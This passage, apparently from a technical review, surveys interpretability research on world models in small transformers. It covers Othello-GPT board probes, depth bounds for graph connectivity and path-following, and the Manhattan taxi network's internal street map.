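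Poor play can also be mistaken for poor tracking of the board. Karvonen had the 16-layer network play a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. The network's win rate was 69.6 per cent from the normal starting position but only 16.7 per cent when the game began with 20 random moves. When Karvonen added a direction representing player skill to the network's activations, the win rate after random openings rose to 43.2 per cent. Much of the drop therefore seems to occur because the network predicts the moves of weak players after an opening that only weak players would produce.

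### Othello-GPT

Othello has simpler rules than chess. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and discs never move. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. All trapped discs then change colour. The board starts with four discs in the centre, so a game has at most 60 moves.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million random legal Othello games. Each token gave only the square of a move. The model's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01 per cent of cases. When the researchers removed all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent.

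A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was wrong on at least 20.4 per cent of squares, not much better than the 26.7 per cent for an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer cut the error to 1.7 per cent, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

They also edited the activations until the probe decoded a board with one disc changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on that board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both missing and wrongly included moves. On boards that no legal game can reach, the edit lowered the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

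*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe works almost perfectly if it classifies discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, where "mine" means the discs of the player about to move. Let *m* be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let *t* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The colour of a disc is then the product *mt*, with +1 for black. A probe with a hidden layer can compute this product, but a linear probe can't, because it can only add up weighted inputs and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* has the right sign in all four cases.

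The network can predict legal moves without tracking the discs' colours, because those moves depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move. Nanda and colleagues kept the probe *g* linear in the definition φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) and changed φ, the description of the board. A failed linear probe therefore rules out only the description it was trained to decode. With their new description, they could also edit the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector at each layer, which worked as well as the earlier, more complicated method.

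### What one layer can compute

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller versions of the network. Even a version with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. A linear probe on a one-layer network correctly identified the state of about 91 per cent of squares.

| Network and probe | Wrong squares | Wrong squares per board | Do the predictions follow an edited board? |
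|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers; black, white or empty; linear | 20.4% | 13 | Not tested |
| Eight layers; black, white or empty; one hidden layer | 1.7% | 1.1 | Yes: errors fall from 2.68 to 0.12 |
| Eight layers; mine, yours or empty; linear | 0.4% | 0.3 | Yes: errors fall from 2.72 to 0.10 |
| One layer; mine, yours or empty; linear | About 9% | About 6 | No |

Exact tracking in one layer would be surprising, because flips depend on earlier flips. Suppose Black opens with C5, which turns the white disc on D5 black. White replies with C6, which turns it white again, and Black's next move, D6, turns it black once more. Black could not have played D6 if D5 had still been black. Later in the game, whether a whole row flips may depend on the colour of the disc at its end, and a diagonal flip ten moves earlier may have set that colour.

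In a one-layer transformer, the last position in the move list receives a weighted sum of vectors, one for each move. This sum can record which squares are occupied and, since the players normally alternate, who placed each disc. The feed-forward network can then use patterns in the sum to correct the colours of flipped discs. But no later layer can work out the next flips from the corrected board, so the feed-forward network would need separate neurons for the various chains of flips. The full-size Othello-GPT has 2,048 such neurons per layer, far too few to store the answer for every possible game.

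The 91 per cent score fits this account. Much of it could come from knowing which squares are occupied, who placed each disc, and which squares have discs that are often flipped. Training a linear probe on the list of moves itself, with each move labelled "mine" or "yours", would measure how much. Hazineh and colleagues report no such comparison. Judging what the probe learned by itself would also require a control task.

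In tests, the one-layer network does not use the decoded board. A network with four layers and one head does, and it behaves much like the full-size network. Even in the full-size network, edits in the last two layers have almost no effect, although the probe is about as accurate there as in any other layer. The one-layer result therefore supports only the weakest kind of world-model claim, that one can approximately decode the state.

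### Is there a bound for Othello?

Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would take 60 layers, so the eight-layer Othello-GPT must use some shortcut. Circuit bounds don't rule this out, because they are theorems about growing inputs and the ordinary game has only finitely many possible move sequences. Such a theorem can apply only if the board grows as well.

The studies of Othello-GPT cite no theorem about how hard it is to update an *n*-by-*n* board. The chess proof doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on moving the same five pieces through the same squares repeatedly, and Othello players can place a disc on each square only once. A similar proof would need a new region of the board for every shuffle. The well-known hardness result for Othello, which Iwata and Kasai proved in 1994, is that deciding who wins from a given position on an *n*-by-*n*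 board is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Othello-GPT, however, learned from random games and only had to predict legal moves.

### A bag of heuristics

The leading explanation of how eight layers are enough for the network is that it applies many local rules, sometimes called a bag of heuristics. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example that Lin and colleagues found in 2024. One neuron in an early layer responds when A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved.

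This is correct if the disc on A4 trapped those on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the neuron's conditions don't include the colours of the discs. The move to A4 may have been legal because it flipped discs along a diagonal, and it may have flipped none along the row. In that case the rule gives the wrong answer, and other neurons have to outweigh it.

To find such rules automatically, Singh and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from the contents of the squares, the last move and the discs that move flipped. Each tree uses at most four yes-or-no questions in a row. In layer 5, where many neurons detect legal moves, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced well-explained neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped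 sharply when they removed those neurons.

The rules explain only part of the behaviour. For each playable square, Singh and colleagues chose one line of discs that would make a move there legal and switched off the neurons whose trees respond to it. The probability of the move fell by 0.057 on average when that line was present, and by 0.031 when a different line made the move legal. The network still ranked the legal moves above the illegal ones in 99.4 per cent of cases, so other neurons or attention heads must contribute to the same predictions. Singh and colleagues also mention that Maar found circuits for flips which don't follow such simple rules.

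A long list of local rules can still be exact. In Othello, a move is legal if the square is empty and some line from it passes over one or more of the opponent's discs to one of the player's own. There are 960 such lines on the 8-by-8 board, counting each starting square, direction and length separately and leaving out lines that start from the four central squares. Once the network has computed the board state, a layer with 2,048 neurons has room for one neuron per line, and together those neurons would implement the complete rule for legal moves.

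No list this short exists for working out the board from the moves, because the effect of each move depends on all the flips before it. A rule like the one for A4 replaces that history with a guess based on a few squares. Othello-GPT is more likely to depart from the true rules when working out the board than when using it.

### One board for several games

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested whether the board can be separated from the rules. They trained eight-layer transformers on pairs of games that share a board but follow different rules. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped row flip, so the same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different board positions.

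A network trained on both games stores their boards in nearly the same format. Editing a board in one game with probe directions from the other changed the predicted moves almost as reliably as using the matching probe. The two formats differed most at the squares where the games were most likely to disagree. In another experiment, the second game kept the normal rules but used scrambled names for the squares, and a single rotation of the activations converted one game's representation into the other's.

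A small group of components in layers 4 and 5 determines which rules the network applies. Chawla and colleagues gave it lists of moves that were legal in both games, then measured the probability it assigned to next moves that only one game allows. Normally, 48 per cent of that probability was on moves legal only in ordinary Othello. Steering the components towards ordinary Othello raised this share to 68 per cent, and steering them towards the other game lowered it to 1 per cent.

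These results are the best evidence that the network has a board model built from local rules. If it had only separate shortcuts from lists of moves to predictions, we would not expect one game's board directions to work in another game, or an edited disc to produce the right legal moves on a board that no game can reach. Singh and colleagues also removed the probe's directions after layer 5 and trained a new linear probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 per cent, the level of guessing, so the network seems to hold only one linear copy of the board at that layer.

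The best evidence for the opposite view, that the rules merely make a board decodable, comes from late in the game. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Towards the end, most empty squares are legal, so the network can do well with cues such as whether a square is surrounded. The probe also becomes less accurate then. Perhaps the network doesn't compute the complete board because simpler cues are enough, or perhaps it uses those cues because it can't compute the complete board. In either case, part of its behaviour doesn't depend on the complete board.

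But edits to the network's internal board still work in the second half of the game, where they reduce the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. So the network continues to use the board even when other cues would often be enough. On balance, the experiments suggest that the network uses the board along with some shortcuts around it. They don't show that it always updates the board according to the true rules.

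MetaOthello also reports a case where the board model fails. In the variant DelFlank, a move removes the trapped discs instead of flipping them. Some lists of moves are legal in both DelFlank and ordinary Othello, but random DelFlank games almost never produce one longer than about twelve moves. On these lists, a probe at layer 5 was right on only 67 per cent of squares for the DelFlank board, compared with 99 per cent for the ordinary board. Steering the network towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77 per cent. That probe is accurate on typical DelFlank games, so the network tracks the DelFlank board on the kinds of list that were common in training but largely stops tracking it on rarer ones that are also legal.

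DelFlank is a natural candidate for a bound like the one for chess. Removing discs frees their squares for new moves, so games on the same 8-by-8 board can last much longer than 60 moves. Chawla and colleagues stopped all their games at 60.

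## Reachability and mazes: how many layers a path needs

A game transcript gives only the moves, so a network has to work out the board. A maze prompt can list every passage, and the maze then stays the same from line to line, but the list doesn't show which places a traveller can reach from a given starting point. In graph terms, places are nodes, passages are edges, and the question of whether a path joins two nodes is called reachability or connectivity. If the path is long, a straightforward search needs many steps, and a transformer has only its layers in which to carry them out.

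### A shuffle puzzle drawn as a maze

Any list of cup shuffles can be redrawn as a maze. For *n* moves, the maze has *n* + 1 columns of five rooms, with one room for each place. A room in one column is joined to a room in the next if the move between them carries a cup from the first place to the second. Each cup then has its own path through the maze, and cup A, which starts in place 1, ends in place 3 exactly when the first room of the first column connects to the third room of the last. Two cups never share a place, so their paths never meet, and walking backwards never leads onto another cup's path. Connectivity is therefore at least as hard as tracking five cups, even when the edges have no direction.

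With two rooms per column, the same drawing shows whether a list contains an odd or even number of swaps. As with the cups, transformers with constant precision and a fixed number of layers cannot solve this problem, and the proof does not rely on any conjecture.

The complexity class of graph connectivity depends on whether the edges have a direction. Reingold proved in 2005 that logarithmic space is enough for undirected graphs, and connectivity is among the hardest problems in that class. With one-way edges, the problem is complete for nondeterministic logarithmic space (NL), where a program may guess each next step and must answer "yes" exactly when some series of guesses reaches the goal. NL contains logarithmic space and therefore all the smaller classes. If a transformer with logarithmic precision and a fixed number of layers decided undirected connectivity for graphs of every size,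 TC0 would equal logarithmic space. If it decided directed connectivity, TC0 would equal NL. Either result would also make TC0 equal to NC1, so the impossibility results for mazes rest on safer assumptions than the one for five cups.

### Eight nodes in three rounds

Take a path of eight nodes with edges from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and so on up to 8. Keep a table that records, for every pair (*i*, *j*), whether *j* is at most *r* edges ahead of *i*. At first *r* is 1. In each round, apply the rule

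*j* is within 2*r* of *i* if some *k* is within *r* of *i* and *j* is within *r* of *k*.

After one round, node 1 reaches node 3. After two rounds, it reaches node 5. In the third round, it reaches node 8 through node 5, which is four edges from node 1 and three from node 8. Moving one edge per round would take seven rounds. Mathematicians call this method repeated squaring because each round multiplies a matrix of zeros and ones by itself, with "or" in place of addition. Each round doubles the distance covered, so about log₂ *n* rounds are enough for *n* nodes, and a constant-depth circuit can do each round. The doubling method for shuffles works the same way.

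Merrill and Sabharwal turned this into a transformer for directed and undirected graphs. It has one token for each entry of the table and *n*³ blank tokens, one for each triple (*i*, *k*, *j*). In one layer, each blank reads the entries for (*i*, *k*) and (*k*, *j*). In the next, each entry (*i*, *j*) checks whether any of its blanks found both entries true. Including the layers that set up the table and read out the answer, the transformer needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers. Eight nodes need 24 layers and 512 blanks. A model with 32 layers can handle 128 nodes but needs about two million blanks. With 80 layers the limit is 2.1 billion nodes, which would need about 10²⁸ blanks, so the number of blanks becomes impractical before the number of layers does.

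*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows that one layer of attention can triple the reach rather than double it. Suppose each node has a token that records every node within *r* edges. Node *i* attends to each node *j* whose record overlaps its own, so *j* can be up to 2*r* edges away. Node *i* then copies *j*'s record, which extends *r* edges further. Its own record now covers every node within 3*r* edges, and the eight-node path takes two layers.

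Ye and colleagues study a simplified transformer without softmax or feed-forward networks, in which each layer appends its output to the vector instead of adding it. They prove that *L* such layers can decide connectivity on every graph in which connected nodes are at most 3ᴸ edges apart. If the weights are nonnegative, the network fails on some graph whose farthest connected nodes are 3ᴸ + 1 edges apart. This result gives the distance at which a particular network must start to fail, which the circuit bounds do not. The depth limit applies even though the vectors are long enough to hold an entry for every node.

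### Hops and rounds of messages

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, reduce path-following to a task on strings. One hop goes from a letter to the letter just after its last earlier occurrence. In the string c a d b a c b, start at the final b. The earlier b is followed by a, so the first hop leads to that a. The earlier a is followed by d, so the second hop leads to d. If each hop is drawn as an arrow, each position has at most one outgoing arrow, which points to an earlier position. The *k*-hop task is to follow *k* arrows.

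A position can look up its own arrow, then redirect it to wherever the arrow at its destination points. Each layer that repeats this step doubles the number of hops the arrow covers. Sanford and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers are enough to follow *k* hops, with one attention head and a width that doesn't grow with the input.

They also trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters and up to 16 hops. Four layers handled up to 4 hops, five layers up to 8, and six layers all 16. The trained networks doubled their reach with each of these extra layers, although the construction would allow 7 hops with four layers and 15 with five. Their attention patterns closely matched the arrows in the construction.

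To find out whether fewer layers could be enough, Sanford and colleagues compare transformers with massively parallel computation, a theoretical model of a data centre. Many machines split an input of *N* words, but each has room for only about *N*ᵟ words, where δ is less than 1. In each round, a machine computes any function of what it holds, then sends and receives no more words than fit in its memory. An algorithm's efficiency is measured by the number of rounds it needs.

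An attention layer resembles such a round, since each position gathers a limited amount of information and then processes it alone. Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with *R* + 1 layers can simulate a procedure with *R* rounds, if its width grows roughly as the fourth power of a machine's memory. They also prove that a procedure can simulate a transformer with *L* layers in a number of rounds proportional to *L*, using about *N*² machines. They convert a known procedure into a transformer that finds the connected parts of a graph with a number of layers proportional to log *D*, where *D* is the largest distance within any part. Its width grows only as a small power of *N*. For a closely related problem, a message-passing network of the same width needs a number of layers that grows as a power of *N*, because its messages can travel only along the graph's edges.

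The matching lower bound assumes the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, which says that telling one ring of *N* nodes from two rings of *N*/2 nodes takes a number of rounds proportional to log *N*. (The six-node ring and two triangles are the smallest case, but here the nodes have names.) If the conjecture holds, a transformer whose total width is well below *D* needs at least on the order of log *D* layers to decide connectivity. This is stronger than the circuit bound, which rules out a fixed number of layers but not, say, a number that grows like log log *D*.

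The conjecture is also a stronger assumption, because proving it would show that NC1 differs from logarithmic space, and therefore that TC0 does too. Parallel machines can evaluate any NC1 circuit in a constant number of rounds by cutting it into slabs so thin that each gate at the bottom of a slab depends on at most *N*ᵟ wires at the top. If the ring problem needs a growing number of rounds, it is therefore outside NC1, although it is in logarithmic space. Sanford and colleagues treated the conjecture as unproven in February 2024. It was still unproven in August 2026, since whether TC0 equals logarithmic space was still an open question.

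### A bound without a conjecture

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit on depth without relying on any conjecture. The task is also to follow a chain of lookups, but the prompt gives the lookup tables in reverse order, with the last step's table first. The prompt ends with the starting value and an extra number for each step after the first. Each of these later steps looks up the previous result together with its extra number.

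The causal mask, which lets a position read only earlier positions, is what makes this hard. In the *k*-hop task, positions can combine their arrows in advance. Here the positions that hold the tables cannot see the extra numbers, so they would have to prepare for every possible combination. The positions at the end have to find one result after another. Chen and colleagues show that *L* + 1 layers are enough for *L* tables, with a network whose size grows only as a power of log *n* for a prompt of *n* tokens. But *L* layers always fail if

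*Hdp* ≤ *n* to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ

where *H* is the number of attention heads, *d* the width of each and *p* the number of bits per entry. The product *Hdp* is roughly the number of bits that a layer can deliver to one position.

This condition makes the bound useless for real models. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256. A small network with one head, 64 entries per vector and 16 bits per entry has *Hdp* = 1,024, so the theorem applies to it only for prompts of at least 1,024²⁵⁶ tokens, a number with 771 digits. The earlier *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves a far more practical bound for a single layer. One layer cannot compose two functions on *n* elements if *H*(*d* + 1)*p* is less than *n* log *n*. A one-layer network with the same dimensions therefore cannot compose functions on 145 or more elements.

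Without a causal mask, every position could first fetch the extra numbers, and doubling would work again. Chen and colleagues note that a number of layers proportional to log *L* is then enough. They also show that proving a comparable bound for unmasked transformers would be a breakthrough in circuit theory, which is why results about those networks still rely on conjectures. A single layer can also solve the task in *L* steps if the model writes down the result of each step. The number of layers a path needs thus depends on the order in which the prompt presents the graph, as well as on the graph itself.

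### Growing sets of reachable nodes

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Kim, He and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer without a causal mask to find paths in directed graphs of up to 41 nodes. Given a list of edges, a start and a goal, the model had to output the next node on a path from start to goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps one must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

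Ordinary random graphs rarely need a lookahead of more than two, and a network trained on them did badly on problems with a lookahead of five. When the training problems were spread evenly over lookaheads from 1 to 20, the network was almost perfect on all of them. To find out how, the researchers changed attention weights one at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer. In nearly all test problems, each node's position held a set of nodes reachable from that node, and attention merged overlapping sets. The researchers found no such pattern when they analyzed an untrained network the same way.

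This is repeated squaring done for all nodes together, though not very efficiently, because many merges did not use the largest sets available. If the first layer reads the edges and the other five double the reach, six layers could cover 32 steps, far more than the training problems required. A network trained on lookaheads up to 12 managed 13 and 14 but nothing longer. Its six layers were enough for 20, so the limit came from the training data rather than the number of layers.

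Ye and colleagues found that trained networks could reach their theoretical limit. Their simplified transformers were more than 99 per cent accurate for nodes up to 9 edges apart with two layers and up to 27 with three, but unreliable beyond those distances. An ordinary two-layer transformer had the same 9-edge limit.

But high accuracy on random graphs did not always mean that a network had learned to search. One ordinary two-layer transformer was almost perfect on new random graphs like those it had trained on, but it made at least one error on almost every graph made of two separate chains of ten nodes. Paths in these chains have at most nine edges, so the limit does not explain the failure. Ye and colleagues trace it to training graphs with paths beyond the network's reach. On those graphs, the network can improve its score only by guessing, for example that two nodes with many neighbours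 are connected. After training only on graphs with distances of at most nine, the network also succeeded on the chains.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of a depth limit inside a trained network. They trained a six-layer transformer with a causal mask and one attention head per layer on binary trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the edges in random order, then a goal and the root, and the network writes the path from root to goal. It got the whole path right on 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

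The first layer copies the upper node of each edge into the position of the lower node. A probe on that position identified the edge perfectly after this layer and hardly at all before it. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, explain why a network would use a layer for this. They prove that a one-layer transformer needs an *Hdp* proportional to *N*² just to find where an edge leads in a dense graph of *N* nodes. With a first layer that joins the two ends of each edge, an *Hdp* proportional to *N* log *N* is enough for a complete search that writes out its steps.

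Starting from the goal, the attention head in each of the other five layers can look up the edge above the current node and move one step towards the root. Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. To test it, they replaced a head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head writes only that node, the swap should change nothing. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept nearly all of its performance.

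For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes, which it picks before it has read the goal. It does this at positions whose tokens carry no information it still needs, such as commas. Later layers merge the resulting stretches, so that one from the goal up to B and another from B up to A together lead from the goal to A. After four layers, a probe recovered the expected stretches from these positions with an F1 score of 93 per cent (a measure that penalises both missed and false edges). Replacing the vectors at these positions had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little on paths of five, and a large effect on longer ones.

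A cruder rule covers the remaining cases. The last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children unless they are leaves. On a long path, a wrong branch is often a leaf, so this rule usually favours the right child. Because the model can choose correctly this way without a complete search, its 99.7 per cent accuracy does not prove that it searches every tree completely.

The main chain covers one edge per layer, far less than doubling would allow. The causal mask may be part of the reason. In a shuffled list, an edge's position cannot attend to edges that come later, so it often lacks the edge needed to extend its path. Kim and He's network had no mask and could grow a set at every node.

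The network writes the path one node at a time, so each token gets a new forward pass and brings the path one edge closer to the goal. If the network can also write down wrong turns, depth is no longer an obstacle. Ma and Sojoudi construct a two-layer transformer that performs depth-first search on any directed graph of a given size, moving to an unvisited child if there is one and backtracking otherwise. Extra layers let it look ahead before it moves, by 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ edges for *k* layers, so a six-layer transformer can look nine edges ahead. They also prove that training can find the two-layer version, given suitable data. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the tree task of Brinkmann and colleagues, using one-layer transformers that write the path from the goal up to the root and then reverse it.

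In practice, search can still be hard to learn even when the model writes out its steps. Kim and He found that three-layer models learned to predict the next step of a depth-first search at every graph size they tried, but had more difficulty on larger graphs. Bigger networks did not learn the task more easily.

### Does the network have the maze?

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, studied two six-layer transformers that solve small mazes on a grid. Each prompt lists the open passages as pairs of cells, separated by semicolons, then gives a start and a target. The models wrote the only route between those two cells in 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes, respectively.

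In the first layer, attention heads at each semicolon attend to the two cells just before it. The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. One of the two transformers had a single feature for each passage, while the other had a feature specific to the passage and a general one that appeared at every semicolon.

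When the researchers switched on the feature for a passage that was not in the prompt, the network often produced a route as if that passage were open. Switching a feature off was less effective. The transformer with the general semicolon feature could not process prompts with more passages than its training prompts had, but switching on the feature for an additional passage worked in 35 per cent of cases. So the networks use these features, and part of the route-finding can handle more passages than the prompt-reading can.

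Still, this map hardly counts as "learned" by the definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. The prompt already lists every passage, so the first layer mainly combines two neighbouring tokens into one vector. The prompt does not list the connections between distant cells, but the interventions on single passages do not test whether the network represents them.

| Trained network | Layers | Longest path in one forward pass | Compared with theory |
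|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-hop task (Sanford and colleagues) | 5 | 8 hops | Below the 15 hops of the construction |
| Connectivity, simplified transformer (Ye and colleagues) | 3 | 27 edges | At the limit proved for non-negative weights |
| Directed graphs (Kim and He) | 6 | 20 steps, the most in training | Below the 32 that doubling would allow |
| Trees (Brinkmann and colleagues) | 6 | 5 edges by the main chain, more with merged pieces | Main chain far below doubling |
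| Mazes (Spies and colleagues) | 6 | Not measured | Passage features lie outside the depth bounds |

"The network has the maze" can therefore mean that it stores the passages or that it can determine which places they connect. One layer can store the passages of a maze of any size if its vectors have enough bits to name the cells, and no theorem about connectivity contradicts this. The circuit bound rules out determining the connections in mazes of every size with a fixed number of layers, unless TC0 equals logarithmic space. For mazes of limited size, a claim that the network can determine connections must state a distance, such as "up to nine edges".

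Failure on a long route is weak evidence that the map is wrong. In the tree network, every edge is readable after the first layer, but the chain from the goal stops after five edges. To distinguish a wrong map from a search that is too short, a researcher could open a passage at increasing distances from the traveller and check whether the next step changes when it should. If the edits work nearby but fail beyond some distance, and that distance is greater in deeper networks, the search is too short. If they fail at random distances, the stored passages are suspect. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) draw a similar distinction in *World Modeling in Transformers* for a network trained on taxi routes, which has an accurate internal street map but still makes illegal turns.

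## The Manhattan taxi model: incoherent behaviour and a faithful internal map

Two research teams disagree about a network that has an accurate map of Manhattan but still makes illegal turns. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) judged the network by its routes and concluded that it was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues examined the same network's activations and found a nearly complete street map.

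Vafa's team represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and labelled each street with one of eight compass directions. A ride is a line of text with the origin, the destination, a list of turns such as "N NW E", and an end marker. No intersection has two exits with the same label, so the origin and the turns determine the taxi's position. The researchers trained transformers from scratch to predict the next token on three sets of rides, all with fewer than 100 turns. The first set contained shortest paths, the second contained shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third contained random walks. They trained the disputed 48-layer network on the random walks.

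### Compression and distinction

Two lists of symbols are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, shows that the smallest finite-state system that reads such lists and separates the legal ones from the illegal ones has one state for each class of equivalent lists. Any two of its states therefore differ in at least one legal continuation, though that continuation may be long.

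Suppose four intersections lie in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, with two-way streets between neighbours. A taxi starts at 1. The routes "east, west, east" and "east, east, west" both end at 2, so the same continuations are legal after both. If a network allows "east, east" after one route but not after the other, it makes a compression error.

The shorter route "east, east" ends at 3. The taxi can go east or west from either 2 or 3, so we cannot distinguish the two intersections by checking only the next turn. But two more turns east are legal only from 2. A network that allows them after both routes, or after neither, makes a distinction error.

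For Manhattan, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination, because the end marker is legal only at the destination. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the network gives every token in it a probability above 1 per cent. To measure compression, they take two routes to the same state, sample 30 continuations after one route, and check whether the network also allows them after the other. The pair fails if the network rejects even one. They score distinction by recall, the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network also treats as distinguishing, and by precision, the share of continuations the network treats as distinguishing that really are.

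The usual test checks whether the network's top prediction is a legal turn, and it is much weaker. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network with perfect next-token predictions has recovered the whole system, but a nearly perfect score guarantees very little. Their example is a version of Connect 4 with columns 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move on more than 99 per cent of boards.

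### How the taxi networks scored

| Measurement by Vafa and colleagues | Shortest paths | Altered shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid rides without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid rides, 1% of turns replaced at random | 69% | 52% | 99% |
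| Valid rides, 75% of turns replaced at random | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Valid rides, 75% replaced by the least likely legal turn | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The networks trained on shortest paths do well until they are forced off their route. One of them found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new pairs of origin and destination, but when detours were forced at one turn in a hundred, almost a third of its rides failed. The network trained on random walks handles detours far better and almost never confuses two states. It fails the compression test on half of the states, but scores 100 per cent if the test compares only the next turn.

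A model can pass these tests. When Vafa and colleagues tested the Othello-GPT trained on random games, it scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for distinction. This fits the evidence from probes and edits that the model uses an internal board. A version trained on championship games scored zero for compression.

The researchers also drew the map that the random-walk network's rides implied. They sampled rides between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and used the true street wherever a turn was legal. After an illegal turn, their program added the false street that allowed the longest run of following turns. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that headed east, and flyovers across other streets. For comparison, they corrupted random turns in correct rides at the network's error rate, and those rides produced a much cleaner map.

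This comparison rules out random errors in writing the output, but the model could still have the right map and sometimes track the taxi's position incorrectly.

Better training improved the scores. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained narrower networks on the same random walks, going through the data six times instead of once. An ordinary network scored 0.65 for compression and completed 85 per cent of rides in which random detours replaced three quarters of its turns. Adding a training goal that makes the network's last-layer vector predictable from the previous one and the latest token raised these figures to 0.71 and 95 per cent. A network trained to predict several turns ahead also completed 95 per cent, but its compression score was only 0.64, so the two measures don't always improve together.

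### Finding the intersections

Beckmann and colleagues looked for representations of intersections in the random-walk network, using a method simpler than a trained probe. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. The difference is a direction in the residual stream representing that intersection. To decode a new state, they picked the intersection whose average was closest. At layer 18, this method was right 99.7 per cent of the time, and it decoded 99.6 per cent of intersections correctly on at least nine visits out of ten.

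To test whether the network uses these directions, the researchers "teleported" the taxi. Suppose the taxi is just west of its destination, so the correct move is east. At layer 11, the researchers subtract the direction for this intersection and add the direction for one just south of the destination. If the network now goes north, it is acting as if the taxi were at the new intersection. In a sample of 200 such cases, it made the move that suited the new position 93 per cent of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8 per cent of the time when the edit used the directions of random intersections. The test was possible at 4,202 intersections, and at 94 per cent of them the edit worked in more than half of the trials. Each trial was a one-move ride to an adjacent intersection, so the test shows that the network uses its position, but not how well it does so late in a long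 ride.

Streets are harder to test than intersections. Sending an intersection's direction straight to the network's output step gives the exact set of legal turns in 99.4 per cent of cases, but it doesn't show where each turn leads. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction into an averaged ride, fed the network a turn, and measured which other intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent.

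The researchers also trained a linear probe for each of the eight turns to predict the next intersection from ordinary ride states. The probes were right in 89.2 per cent of cases at intersections held out from their training. Geography may explain part of this success, since the directions also encode latitude and longitude, and a probe could learn something like "one block north". The test in which the researchers insert a direction avoids this shortcut, because the network itself takes the step. But that test has its own weakness, because in a smaller network its top-five score fell from 59 to 32 per cent during training while the probes and the network's driving both improved. The evidence that the network's updates follow the true streets is therefore good, but weaker than the evidence that it encodes intersections.

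A separate mechanism steers towards the destination. Beckmann and colleagues sorted ride states into 16 groups by the bearing of the destination and used the group averages to define a plane in the activations. The angle within this plane, which they call a goal compass, gives the bearing with a median error of 18 degrees. When they fixed the angle, the taxi drove in the direction they chose. When they removed the plane, more than 99 per cent of moves were still legal, but for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that arrived fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

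### More places than dimensions

The network stores 4,516 intersection directions in vectors with 1,600 entries, and most of the variation among the directions lies in only 244 dimensions. The directions can't all be at right angles to one another, so they overlap. Storing more features than a space has dimensions is called superposition.

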